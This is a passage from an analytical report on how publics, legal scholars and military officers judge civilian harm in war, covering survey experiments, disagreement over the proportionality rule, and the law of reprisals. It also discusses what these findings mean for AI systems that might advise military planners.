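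Their 3,000 American respondents read that the United States had invaded a fictional country called Esor. Each compared five pairs of air attacks and five pairs of strategies for the whole war. The text never mentioned law or morality. The researchers wanted to know whether the choices most resembled instrumental, legal or moral reasoning. Instrumental reasoning means seeking victory with few losses to one's own side, and legal reasoning means following international humanitarian law (IHL). They based moral reasoning on one theory, reductive individualism, which holds that a civilian who contributes to an unjust war has less protection than one who doesn't.

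The table shows how much each change altered the chance that people would choose an option, in percentage points.

| Change in the option | Effect |
|---|---|
| *Air attacks* | |
| Target is a military commander, not a civilian official | +7.5 |
| Target is a military power plant, not a civilian official | +10.1 |
| Contribution to victory is crucial, not insignificant | +19.6 |
| About 2,000 civilians die, not two or fewer | −30.9 |
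| The civilians make a vital contribution to the enemy's war, not none | No clear effect |
| *War strategies* | |
| 200,000 US military casualties, not 200 | −32.5 |
| 20,000 US military casualties, not 200 | About −20 |
| 3 million foreign civilian casualties, not 3,000 | About −20 |
| 80% chance of success, not 40% | +12.9 |
| War costs 36% of GDP a year, not 1% | −7.8 |

People's judgments about air attacks closely resembled international humanitarian law (IHL). They preferred military targets, wanted few civilian deaths and cared little whether the civilians were helping the enemy. The reason for the war did not consistently change how they weighed these factors, although they supported the war itself more when it responded to an imminent threat. The law likewise separates the decision to go to war from how the war is fought. Few people could have been applying rules they had studied,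 since only 7% said they knew a lot about what IHL requires and 22% had never heard of it.

Dill and Schubiger found no clear support for proportionality, because civilian deaths lowered approval of an attack about as much when it was crucial as when it was nearly pointless. That is a demanding test, though, because people whose approval rises with the military gain and falls with the deaths are also weighing one against the other, which is roughly what Article 51 requires of an attacker. The experiment shows that Americans do both. It doesn't show how many deaths they would consider "excessive" for a given gain, and even specialists disagree about that.

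Only the comparisons of strategies included possible American military deaths, and there the pattern changed. Three million foreign civilian casualties reduced support about as much as 20,000 American military ones. People responded to a few widely spaced numbers and probably didn't register the full difference between them, so this shouldn't be read as an exchange rate of 150 to one. But they clearly gave more weight to American soldiers than to foreign civilians, which helps reconcile the earlier results. Americans' preferences come close to the law when only foreigners are at risk, but in the Iran story people had to weigh foreign lives against those of 20,000 Americans.

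Some people also object to particular weapons. In the Iran experiment of 2015, a strike that killed 100,000 people was 11 points less popular when the weapon was nuclear. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a fuller test, a conjoint experiment on 1,046 Americans in January 2023. Expected civilian casualties had the strongest effect on support, but effectiveness and the type of weapon also mattered. People liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional strikes and cluster munitions, and then chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often chose an attack with a weapon they liked over one that was more effective or would kill fewer people.

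So people can hold a rule about means and still care about consequences. The rule can also work against civilians, if it leads people to prefer the deadlier of two attacks because the weapon sounds more ordinary.

### Four Western countries

All this evidence comes from Americans, and some scholars suspected that Americans were unusual. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), ran a survey experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, the French and Americans were about equally willing, and the British were consistently the least willing.

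People in the four countries nevertheless responded to changes in the scenario in the same way. In each, a majority or near-majority would support a nuclear strike if it was more effective than the conventional alternative, and support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. Absolute prohibitions on nuclear weapons or on targeting civilians had little effect on opinion in any of the countries. Dill and colleagues call this a shared consequentialist logic, meaning that people judged the strike mainly by its results.

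People in the four countries weigh the same considerations for and against a strike, but they differ in how much harm they will accept for a given gain. For localisation, this matters more than the ranking, because an AI system adapted to each public would need the same list of considerations with different weights.

The ranking of countries is uncertain because it differs between studies. In the ICRC's 2016 survey, the French were more likely than the British or the Americans to call attacks in populated places wrong. *Kettles of Hawks* finds that the British are the most restrained and that the French differ little from the Americans. The two studies asked about different things, and only Israel holds the same position in both.

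Individuals within these countries differ partly in how much more they value compatriots than foreign civilians, and partly in how strongly they believe in retribution. The 2024 experiment offers indirect evidence of the first difference. Women were more likely than men to choose the nuclear strike in every version that said how many American soldiers would otherwise die, but less likely when the story left those deaths out. The researchers infer that women cared more about protecting the troops. In their comments, people who chose the bomb commonly gave protecting the troops as a reason.

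### Soldiers or civilians

Few governments face a choice between invading Iran and destroying one of its cities, but armies face smaller versions of this dilemma all the time, such as whether to use an air strike or a raid on the apartment block. Measures that lower the risk to one's own soldiers, sometimes by raising the risk to civilians, are called force protection.

Dill, Sagan and Valentino point out in *Inconstant Care* (2023) that planned air operations rarely kill many civilians, but that ground fighting in towns and unplanned strikes to rescue soldiers under fire are much more likely to do so. The law requires "constant care" to spare civilians, but states and lawyers dispute how much risk soldiers must accept to meet that duty.

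Survey experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel tested three possible reasons for putting one's own soldiers before civilians. People might be thinking of their own or their families' safety, believe that soldiers never agreed to run such risks, or value their own nation more. Self-interest did not explain the differences between individuals, but the other two reasons did.

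Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to protect soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians. They also scored higher on nationalism and were less likely to think that soldiers had consented to risk their lives. The difference over consent makes sense because Israel conscripts soldiers, while the American and British forces rely on volunteers. So part of the apparent difference in values may come from a difference in recruitment. A Briton who believed that the three soldiers in the raid were conscripts might answer more like an Israeli.

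*Do Soldiers Get a Say?* supports this reading with a survey and an experiment in the same three countries and France. In all four, support for an operation depended significantly on whether people believed the soldiers favoured it. People thought willing soldiers would fight better, and they disliked sending unwilling ones into danger.

### India, China and Russia

Evidence from outside the West is thinner and almost entirely about nuclear weapons. The fullest source is *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024), which reports three experiments in the United States and one in India. The scenarios included a war with Iran and an attack on a terrorist group's buried nuclear laboratory. Within each scenario, Schwartz changed only the country that used the bomb.

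In India, a majority supported a nuclear strike by India, and support was no lower when the attacker was the United States, a partner of India's. Over a third supported a strike by Pakistan, India's long-standing enemy. Likewise, Americans were as willing to support a strike by France or Israel as one by their own country. They were less willing to support one by Pakistan or Russia, though about two-fifths still did.

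Conventional attacks produced the same difference between friends and rivals. People therefore extend their preference for compatriots to their country's allies and partners, and find the same civilian deaths more acceptable when a friendly country causes them. This conflicts with IHL, which binds every party equally. An AI system that learned its norms from such answers would be stricter with its users' enemies than with their friends.

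Schwartz's review of earlier work cites Smetana and Onderco's finding that Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO in the Baltics. The Russians seem more restrained than the Americans, but they may have been thinking of their own cities, since NATO could strike back with nuclear weapons and Iran, in the American scenario, could not. The surveys in China mentioned earlier resemble the American ones, with majority or near-majority support for nuclear use that brings a military advantage or saves Chinese soldiers.

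### Countries, individuals and questions

The experiments' scenarios and samples differ too much to give a single figure for how much nationality matters, but some gaps are still worth comparing. On the Red Cross question about populated places, the largest gap among the four countries in *Kettles of Hawks* was 31 points, between Israel and France. Among Americans, changing the number of soldiers at risk moved support for the smaller nuclear strike by 36 points, and offering a peace deal moved it by about 16. Showing people a less destructive bomb alongside the one that would kill two million raised support for nuclear use by 12 points.

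People within one country also differ a great deal. Across the versions of the 2024 experiment that promised an end to American losses or gave no number for them, an average of 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Most of that gap disappeared among people with similar attitudes to punishment. Americans with strongly punitive attitudes were almost five times as likely to choose the strike as those with weakly punitive ones, a bigger difference than between many pairs of countries in the Red Cross data.

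Nationality makes some difference. Israelis were more willing to accept foreign civilian deaths in the 2016 survey, *Kettles of Hawks* and *Inconstant Care*. The order of the British, French and Americans changes with the question. No study has yet tested the same scenario about protecting soldiers in India, China and Russia, so nobody can say how far apart those three publics are.

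## Do experts agree on how many civilian deaths are too many?

Members of the public disagree about how much weight to give civilian deaths, military gains and the lives of their own soldiers. Scholars of the laws of war and the military officers who apply them agree on what the rule of proportionality requires and mostly agree on which facts matter. But when researchers asked them how much harm to civilians an attack could justify, neither group reached reasonable agreement.

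### The reasonable military commander

Chatham House (2018) calls the essence of the proportionality rule "uncontroversial". Disagreement arises over the word "excessive", for which the treaty gives no number.

Lawyers usually judge whether civilian harm is excessive by considering what a reasonable commander would decide. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal suggested this "reasonable military commander" standard. It accepted that commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories might disagree in close cases, but it expected many of them to agree when harm was clearly disproportionate. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the reasonable commander as trained and competent, acting in similar conditions and judging in good faith from the information available at the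 time.

Experts disagree about how objective the proportionality standard is. In June 2016 the ICRC and Université Laval brought together about twenty military, academic and government experts from 16 countries. According to Gisel's report on the meeting, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, one expert thought the standard was inherently subjective, even when the commander is honest and rational. Another replied that the law cannot require people to decide subjectively, and that armies don't train commanders to do so.

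The standard works best if reasonable commanders mostly reach the same answer. Agreement matters even more to a developer who wants an AI system to apply the rule, because teaching a model which attacks are excessive, or checking whether it has learned, requires cases with known answers. The developer can collect those answers from trained people if they mostly agree. If their answers are far apart, hardly any of them may be willing to defend the average, and choosing some experts over others means taking a side.

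A test can avoid the problem by covering only the rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military documents. One question describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. The models don't have to decide whether 15 is excessive. Several reviewers checked some of the questions, and the researchers removed those on which the reviewers disagreed. The best models scored about 95%, so they know the rule well, but the score doesn't measure how many deaths a model would accept.

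### Same rule, different numbers

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree on more than the rule. They questioned 289 scholars of the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. All were asked how much incidental harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. One scenario, the bombing of an enemy headquarters, closely resembles the strike on the command post under the apartment block.

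The researchers set three tests of reliability. Convergence means experts give similar answers to the same case. Sensitivity means their answers change when a relevant fact changes. For example, they should accept more harm when the target is more valuable. Robustness means irrelevant influences and biases don't affect the answers much.

The scholars and officers did well on sensitivity, unlike the laypeople, and showed that they understood the principle in the abstract. But neither the scholars nor the officers converged as much as the researchers considered reasonable.

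An invented example shows how people can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose one expert would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a minor command post and six to destroy a major one, while another would accept 20 and 60. Both triple the figure when the target matters three times as much, so both are applying the rule sensibly, yet their answers differ by a factor of ten. In symbols, each of them is using

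permitted deaths = *k* × military value

with a different *k*. Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the problem to the Israel Democracy Institute in much the same way: "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient." The military value is itself a matter of judgement, so two people with the same *k* could still disagree.

The laypeople's poor result seems to conflict with Dill and Schubiger's experiment, in which ordinary Americans clearly preferred attacks that contributed more to victory and killed fewer civilians. But those participants were comparing pairs of attacks, which is probably easier than deciding how much harm a single attack can justify.

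The institute also reports large differences between American and non-American experts, among both officers and academics, and says that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. Among the general public, Israelis were more willing than Americans to protect soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians. The scenarios were different, so this may not be a true reversal, but a developer building in "Israeli norms" would have to decide whether to ask officers or voters. Statman, who helped draft the Israeli army's ethical code, told the institute that officers from other countries accept far more civilian deaths than Israeli officers do. The study can support that claim only for American officers, since it included no other foreign ones.

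### Hawks and doves

An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), gives some idea of where such disagreement comes from. It took place in mid-2013 with 331 Israeli legal experts. About half were law graduates studying for a master's degree, and the rest worked in law in the public or private sector. Each read one of 16 versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportionate.

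The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change in the plan affected the probability that an expert would call it proportionate. Each row adds to the one above it within its group.

| Change in the plan | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| *Purpose* | | |
| To prevent an attack, not to punish one | +20.0 | Yes |
| The attack to be prevented would be severe | −1.2 | No |
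| The targets are senior | +7.6 | No |
| *Harm* | | |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 | Marginally |
| The car is outside the city, with fewer bystanders | +23.7 | Yes |
| The targets are on a motorcycle, so no passengers are at risk | +1.9 | No |

The experts took into account the purpose of the killing and the danger to bystanders, as they should under the law. Surprisingly, the severity of the expected attack made no difference, even though preventing a worse attack is a greater military gain. The researchers suggest that their wording or sample size may explain this.

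Politics made a larger difference than any of these facts. Hawks judged the plan proportionate 90.9% of the time, people in the political centre 78.1% and doves 52.1%. Yet the researchers found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. A safer location for bystanders made both groups more favourable, but hawks were more favourable to begin with. If the scholars and officers in the 2020 experiment also began with different views, that would explain how they could respond to the facts and still not converge.

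The study calls these political preferences "legally irrelevant", which may be a little harsh. A hawk may sincerely believe that killing a militant prevents many attacks, while a dove may believe that it provokes more. The rule requires both to estimate the military advantage but doesn't specify how, so part of the gap could come from disagreement about what works rather than about the value of a bystander's life. The correlation can't separate the two. The experiment also covered only one policy in one country, and it asked participants whether the harm was acceptable, not how many deaths would be too many.

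A more detailed test did not bring the experts closer to agreement. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court required targeted killings to meet several conditions, including that no less harmful means was available, as well as the usual balance of gain against harm. When the researchers counted a plan as proportionate only if an expert said yes at every step, far fewer plans passed, but the gap between hawks and doves did not shrink and may have grown slightly. Everyone had answered the same questions, so this compared two ways of scoring the answers, not two separate procedures. Still, it gives little reason to hope that breaking the judgement into a checklist will make people agree.

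### Judges and wording

Courts also use proportionality when they review laws that restrict people's rights, and van Aaken and Sarel (2022) found more reassuring evidence there. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, they gave administrative judges, law students and other students legal cases that differed only in wording, chosen to nudge them towards upholding or rejecting a legal act. In an earlier version of the paper, van Aaken and Sarel reported that the wording swayed students without legal training most, followed by law students, and barely affected the judges.

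This could mean that legal training protects people from such nudges, or that the people who become judges were always harder to nudge. The judges remained open to other biases in decisions unrelated to proportionality. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* also reports that judges decide cases differently when the facts are framed as gains than when they are framed as losses. An officer could frame the apartment block decision either way, by describing the air strike as saving three soldiers or the raid as losing three.

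Judges who were completely unaffected by wording could still disagree about what is excessive. Judges also have more time than most commanders, and they hear arguments from both sides. An AI system could slant a commander's judgement in a way that has little to do with wording. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which people keep their later judgements close to an early figure, such as a computer's estimate of casualties, even when new information supports a different one.

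### If experts can't supply the number

*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), by three members of the 2020 team, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that focuses on a person's character and on what someone with qualities such as compassion, courage and practical wisdom would do. In war, this would mean considering whether a commander took the civilians' lives seriously, looked honestly for alternatives and was reluctant to kill.

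Armies can train officers with this in mind, and doing so may well save lives. But it doesn't answer the planner's question. A conscientious commander who has checked everything still has to decide whether to kill ten people, and two equally conscientious commanders may disagree about what a good person would do.

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, argues that since nobody agrees on the number, lawyers should look instead at the process before the attack and at how the army investigates harm to civilians afterwards. Outsiders can check a process more easily than someone's character. The danger is that people start to excuse any result if the process was good.

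*Israel, Gaza, and Proportionality* (Quillette, 2023), an opinion piece by a moral philosopher, cites the 2020 experiment and concludes that no experts can give adequate moral guidance on proportionality. It then reinterprets the rule as a duty to make "substantial efforts" to minimise civilian casualties, and judges Israel's campaign in Gaza to be a model of proportionality. But the law already has a separate duty to minimise harm, and under Quillette's reading an army could take every possible care, kill hundreds of people to destroy one truck, and still comply with the proportionality rule. Some experts at the 2016 meeting saw the same risk in targeting procedures that leave proportionality until last, because planners may assume that an attack is proportionate once they have taken all the precautions.

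### What a vague rule can still exclude

People who disagree about where to draw a line may still agree about cases far from it. In the invented example, one expert would accept six deaths in an attack on a major command post and the other would accept 60, but both would reject an attack expected to kill 5,000. According to Gisel, several experts at the meeting argued that commanders who reach different decisions are not necessarily unreasonable, because they share an understanding of the "outer limit".

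Military manuals partly support them. One prohibits bombarding a village because of a single sniper. Another allows an air strike on an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing the field next to it. Some armies use a matrix that rates both the military gain and the harm as low, medium or high, and automatically treats high harm for a low gain as excessive. A developer could program all of this into a machine without finding anyone's *k*.

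The 2020 experiment doesn't refute this reply, since people who disagree on an amount can still reject the same extremes. But the evidence for a shared outer limit comes mostly from the statements of a small group of experts, and the agreed examples are obvious. One participant described a strike that would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of Islamic State, along with two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and felt there was "no straight answer". Others had put the same hypothetical scenario to different militaries and received radically different answers. A rule that excludes only extremes gives no guidance on many of the attacks that armies consider.

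### Ten deaths

The ten deaths expected in the apartment block seem to lie in this disputed middle. Two legal opinions roughly show the range. Israel's High Court said that bombing a building from the air to stop one sniper would be disproportionate if it harmed scores of residents and passers-by. Germany's federal prosecutor said that even dozens of expected civilian casualties would not have been disproportionate in an attack to destroy fuel tankers and kill high-level Taliban. A working command post is usually worth more than a sniper, and ten is fewer than dozens, but that doesn't show that ten deaths would be acceptable.

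Armies do use numbers, but to decide who must approve a strike. The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. Gisel reports that in recent conflicts it has fallen from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero. With a cut-off of 20, the planner's own commander could approve the strike on the apartment block, while with a cut-off of five the decision would go to someone more senior, though the law is the same in both cases. Dorsey fears that such figures nevertheless turn a judgement about one attack into arithmetic that a commander merely signs off, and that AI will speed this up.

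The figures have begun to appear in AI research. Drinkall's benchmark for language models in a simulated conflict takes its threshold for acceptable civilian harm from the US cut-off value. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human and an AI agent assessing proportionality together. It refers to civilian internet outages that "exceed legal thresholds", although the proportionality rule contains no such threshold.

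An AI system answering the planner could do the part that experts do well. It could ask what the post is directing tonight, how reliable the estimate of ten deaths is and whether the raid is feasible, and explain how each answer strengthens or weakens the case for the strike. If it then declared ten deaths proportionate or excessive, it would be claiming a precision that neither the scholars nor the officers had. It could instead tell the planner that competent people would disagree. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that where there is reason for hesitation, the interests of the civilian population should prevail. A planner who followed that advice and remained in doubt would call off the strike. The commentary is guidance and not part of the treaty, so a developer who built this advice into the system would be choosing the more protective reading of the rule.

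## Does one side's violation license reprisals by the other?

A planner may decide that ten deaths would be excessive and still feel that an enemy who shelled a town yesterday has no right to complain. Most states have agreed by treaty that attacks on their civilians do not entitle them to attack the enemy's civilians in return. The United States and the United Kingdom maintain that the law still allows such attacks under strict conditions. Members of the public also disagree with one another, and a country's tolerance of civilian deaths barely predicts how many of its people think one side's violations free the other from the rules.

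### Reprisal, retaliation and revenge

A reprisal is a normally unlawful act of war, committed in response to an enemy's violation to make the enemy stop. In July 1863, during the American Civil War, President Lincoln threatened reprisals against Confederate prisoners to make the Confederacy stop mistreating captured Union soldiers. He ordered his forces to execute a Confederate soldier for every Union soldier the Confederates killed in violation of the laws of war, and to put one to hard labour for every captured Union soldier they enslaved.

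The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law distinguishes reprisals from retaliation, in which a state answers an unfriendly but lawful act, as when two governments expel each other's diplomats. In everyday speech, "retaliation" covers almost any counter-attack, which causes much confusion. Revenge punishes the enemy for what it has already done, and international law never permits it.

A reprisal can look the same as revenge to the people being bombed, but the two differ in purpose and procedure. Moir's *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* lists seven conditions that customary law set for reprisals. The enemy must have broken the law first, and the aim must be to make it comply again. The state must have tried every other way to secure compliance, and it must give reasonable notice and announce the act as a reprisal. The act must be proportionate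 to the original violation, the government must authorise it, and it must end once the enemy complies. Proportionality here differs from proportionality in the rule on civilian harm because it doesn't take military advantage into account.

The planner in the apartment block case meets at most one of these conditions, and even that one is uncertain, because a shell that lands in a town may have been aimed at a barracks. Nobody has protested or warned the enemy, and the government has not decided on a reprisal.

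These conditions apply only during a war. In *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*, Darcy (2003) distinguishes wartime reprisals from armed reprisals in peacetime, whose legality depends on the rules about going to war.

### A shrinking list of targets

States have gradually narrowed whom and what they may target in reprisals. They banned reprisals against prisoners of war in 1929. They extended the ban in 1949 to the wounded and sick, medical staff and civilians in occupied territory, and in 1954 to cultural property. None of these bans covered civilians living in the enemy's own country.

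In 1977, Article 51(6) of Additional Protocol I prohibited attacking civilians in reprisal. Other articles prohibit reprisals against civilian objects, food and water supplies, the natural environment, dams and nuclear power stations. That leaves enemy fighters and military objectives, which an army may attack anyway. A lawful reprisal under the Protocol can therefore only mean using a permitted weapon in a forbidden way, or a forbidden weapon that no treaty bans in all circumstances.

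Under Article 51(8), the enemy's shelling of the town does not change how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

States voted 77 to 1 in favour of Article 51, with 16 abstentions. France cast the only vote against, calling the article contrary to existing law. Moir counts 174 parties to the Protocol today, including France. The non-parties include the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye, several of which fight more often than most parties do.

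Britain joined the Protocol with a reservation. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain considers itself entitled to take measures that the Protocol would otherwise forbid, solely to make the enemy stop. It must first give a formal warning, and the decision must come from the highest level of government. France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer declarations. Germany and Italy, for instance, said they would react to serious violations with all means that international law allows, which leaves open whether it allows reprisals against civilians.

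### Does the ban bind everyone?

For states outside the Protocol, and for Britain, the answer depends on customary law. In the *Kupreškić* case in 2000, the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal held that custom bans reprisals against civilians in every armed conflict. Britain's military manual calls the reasoning unconvincing and contrary to most state practice, and several prominent scholars agree. Moir accepts much of the criticism. The treaty already bound both sides in that war, so the tribunal did not need to decide what custom required. The International Criminal Court nevertheless took the same view in 2011.

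The ICRC is more cautious than either court. Rule 146 of its customary-law study prohibits reprisals against people whom the Geneva Conventions protect, which covers civilians in enemy hands. For civilians under bombardment, the ICRC finds it difficult to conclude that a customary ban exists yet, but equally difficult to say that a right to attack them in reprisal still exists. In civil wars, however, Rule 148 gives the parties no right of reprisal at all.

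Moir builds on that last rule. Article 3, which all four Geneva Conventions share, forbids violence against people taking no part in the fighting "at any time and in any place whatsoever". It was written for civil wars, but the International Court of Justice has treated it as a minimum for all wars. It would be odd if civilians had less protection from reprisals in a war between states than in a civil war. The objection is that Article 3 seems to protect people the enemy already holds and contains little about bombing. Christopher Greenwood, a leading critic of the tribunal, calls it a very thin basis for a customary rule.

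Governments have taken inconsistent positions on reprisals. In 2007 Britain voted for a UN General Assembly resolution restating that nobody may attack civilians, including in reprisal, and the United States cast the only vote against it. In 2022 a UN body of legal experts proposed a ban on reprisals against the natural environment. Britain, France, Israel and the United States replied that such a ban was not customary law, while Germany welcomed the proposal. Yet France's military manual of the same year prohibits all reprisals against civilians.

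Moir concludes that a customary ban more likely than not exists. However, it would not bind Britain or the United States, because a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming is exempt from it. This seems a fair reading of a messy record, though it leaves two states with very capable air forces outside the ban.

The legal dispute reflects a practical one about whether the threat of reprisals protects civilians. The United States argues that it does, and that the Protocol removes a significant deterrent. Opponents reply that reprisals kill people who had no part in the original violation and usually provoke more attacks. The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s supports the opponents. Iraq justified some of its attacks on civilians as reprisals, and in 1984 the UN Secretary-General described reprisals and counter-reprisals that were causing "mounting loss of life". Cases like this one can't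 settle the matter, because the record doesn't show attacks that the threat of reprisals prevented.

Even on the British view, an officer cannot order a reprisal, so an AI system can tell a planner from any country that yesterday's shelling does not justify an excessive strike today. The law is unsettled only for a government that is not a full party to the ban, has warned its enemy and has exhausted the alternatives.

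### What the public thinks

Greenwood has also argued that a ban on answering attacks in kind is a moral stance that "public opinion will not sustain". The closest thing to a test of this claim is a question in the ICRC's 2016 survey, which asked whether combatants who do not respect the laws of war give the other side the right to disrespect those laws too. Overall, 36% said yes, 48% said no and 16% did not answer.

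The table shows the answers in per cent, starting with the country where the highest share of people said yes. The last column repeats the share who called it wrong to attack fighters in a populated place knowing that many civilians would die.

| Country | Yes | No | Don't know or refused | Attack in populated place "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 59 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Afghanistan | 49 | 36 | 16 | 81 |
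| Nigeria | 48 | 49 | 3 | 81 |
| South Sudan | 48 | 30 | 22 | 52 |
| Israel | 39 | 43 | 18 | 23 |
| Iraq | 36 | 54 | 10 | 77 |
| Palestine | 35 | 53 | 12 | 56 |
| Russia | 33 | 51 | 17 | 68 |
| United States | 33 | 44 | 23 | 36 |
| Colombia | 30 | 68 | 2 | 77 |
| France | 30 | 67 | 4 | 54 |
| Ukraine | 25 | 60 | 15 | 79 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 57 | 20 | 46 |
| Syria (Syrians in Lebanon) | 19 | 66 | 15 | 66 |
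| Switzerland | 13 | 79 | 9 | 68 |
| Yemen | 4 | 93 | 2 | 100 |
| *All 16 countries (published total)* | 36 | 48 | 16 | 59 |

A majority said no in ten countries, and a majority said yes only in China. This is weak evidence against Greenwood's prediction, because respondents were considering an unnamed enemy, whereas Greenwood had in mind a public whose own towns are under attack.

Almost the same share of people said yes in conflict-affected countries (37%) as in the rest (36%). More people in conflict-affected countries said no (55% against 46%), mainly because fewer were undecided. When every country is weighted equally, the gap in "no" answers shrinks to 55% against 53%.

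The question measures belief in reciprocity, the view that one side's duty to obey the law depends on the other side's obeying it, which is much broader than support for reprisals. It concerns the rights of combatants, but even states that defend reprisals reserve the decision for governments. It also doesn't specify which rules the other side may break in response, or why, so respondents could say yes whether they were picturing a banned type of bullet or a massacre.

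### Two rankings that don't match

The share of people in a country who called attacks in populated places wrong has no clear relationship to the share who said yes to reciprocity. The correlation between the two columns is −0.17 across the 16 countries and +0.13 without Yemen, whose answers are implausibly uniform. With so few countries, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. If some countries were simply more permissive about war than others, the correlation would be close to −1, because the countries where few people called such attacks wrong would also be those where many said yes to reciprocity.

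China is the clearest example of the mismatch. Three-quarters of Chinese respondents called attacks in populated places wrong, more than twice the share of Americans, but China also had by far the largest share who thought that one side's violations free the other side from the rules. Fewer than half of Britons called such attacks wrong, yet only 23% accepted reciprocity. Israel had the smallest share who called such attacks wrong, but its share accepting reciprocity was only slightly above the overall figure. The Swiss were fairly strict on both questions.

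The Chinese answers are consistent, because a person can believe both that armies must spare civilians and that this duty ends if the enemy violates it. But a developer who gave each country a single setting, from strict to permissive, would misrepresent China on one of the two questions.

Answers to another question in the same survey track the reciprocity answers much more closely. It asked how strongly the threat of punishment by international courts influences combatants. In China 81% thought it had a strong influence, compared with 75% in Nigeria and 17% in Switzerland. Across the 16 countries, the correlation between this answer and saying yes to reciprocity is about +0.8, with or without Yemen. One might have expected the opposite, since the Yugoslavia tribunal argued that war crimes trials now do the job that reprisals once did. Perhaps people who believe that threats control fighters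 see both trials and retaliation as useful threats. This is only a guess, because national averages can't show whether the same individuals hold both beliefs.

### Law as a promise or a bargain

Bryan Peeler, a political scientist, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that reciprocity often supports the law. Soldiers who treat prisoners well hope the enemy will do the same for their captured comrades, and governments that show restraint expect respect from other states. In his view, the gravest abuses happen when one side decides that mutual obligations don't extend to the other.

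Experiments suggest that many Americans see the law as a bargain. *A Clash of Norms* (Chu, 2019) tested opinion on prisoners of war, the first group that states protected from reprisals. People's views on how the United States should treat its prisoners depended on how the enemy behaved. The effect was largest among those who believed that the United States had a legal commitment to treat prisoners humanely. Those respondents apparently understood the commitment as conditional, although the Geneva Conventions make it unconditional.

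Earlier studies had found no such effect. Chu attributes this to their control groups, which were told nothing about the enemy. Anyone in those groups who assumed the enemy was abusive would answer much like people who had been told this.

*Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators*, which uses the Red Cross survey of 1999, is more encouraging. In 11 countries, people who had come across the laws of war were less likely to support abuses, and the link was stronger for the treatment of prisoners than for attacks on civilians. This may only mean that humane people take more interest in the law. The finding is also compatible with Chu's result, since knowing the law could make people more restrained on average even if their restraint still depends on the enemy's. An AI system that cites the Geneva Conventions to someone who thinks this way should add that they still apply when the enemy violates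 them.

*The Laws of War and Public Opinion* (Chilton, 2015) tested whether public opinion pressures governments to obey the laws of war. In an early version of the scenario, from Chilton's poster *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, rebels attack the capital of an American ally, and US aircraft bomb them. The rebels then take shelter in civilians' homes, where the pilots can't tell them from the civilians. Participants learned what the president decided to do and said whether they approved. The 2015 results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply with the laws of war when they expect the other side to comply too.

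In this scenario, as in the apartment block one, the enemy has put civilians at risk by hiding among them. The bombs would still be meant for the rebels, so the bombing wouldn't be a reprisal. People who approved might have thought that the rebels had forfeited the protection of the rules, or that bombing was the only way to save the capital.

### The wish to punish

Some support for harsh measures comes more from a wish to punish the enemy than from a wish to change its behaviour. *An Eye for an Eye* (Liberman, 2006) examined American opinion on the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, using support for the death penalty as a sign of retributiveness, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The evidence suggested that more retributive people were more willing to back these wars. This fits the link Dill and colleagues found in four countries between retributiveness and attitudes to nuclear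 strikes.

In *War and Revenge*, Stein (2015) extends the idea to whole countries, arguing that beliefs about revenge vary between countries and that leaders of more vengeful populations find it easier to win support for a war. Democracies that kept the death penalty longer were significantly more likely to start conflicts. The death penalty is an indirect measure of vengefulness, though, and countries that kept it longer may differ in many other ways. Starting a war is also different from breaking the rules while fighting one. The four countries with the most "yes" answers on reciprocity in 2016 all had the death penalty, but so did Yemen, which had the fewest.

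Retributive people want the enemy to suffer for what it did, a motive that the law of reprisals rules out. Unlike a punishment, a reprisal is supposed to stop when the enemy complies. Evidence that people are retributive therefore shows a desire for revenge, and it may greatly overstate their support for reprisals as the law defined them.

Most surveys cover reciprocity in general, so there is little data on reprisals specifically. A better survey would describe an enemy that is bombing towns, then vary whether the government has given a warning, whether a reprisal would probably stop the bombing, and whether it would hit soldiers or civilians. People who supported the reprisal only when it was likely to work would be applying roughly the same test as the old law, while those who supported it regardless would be seeking revenge. Without such a survey, nobody knows how many people in Britain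 or elsewhere share the position that the British government has reserved.

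## How do the people who suffer the violence judge it?

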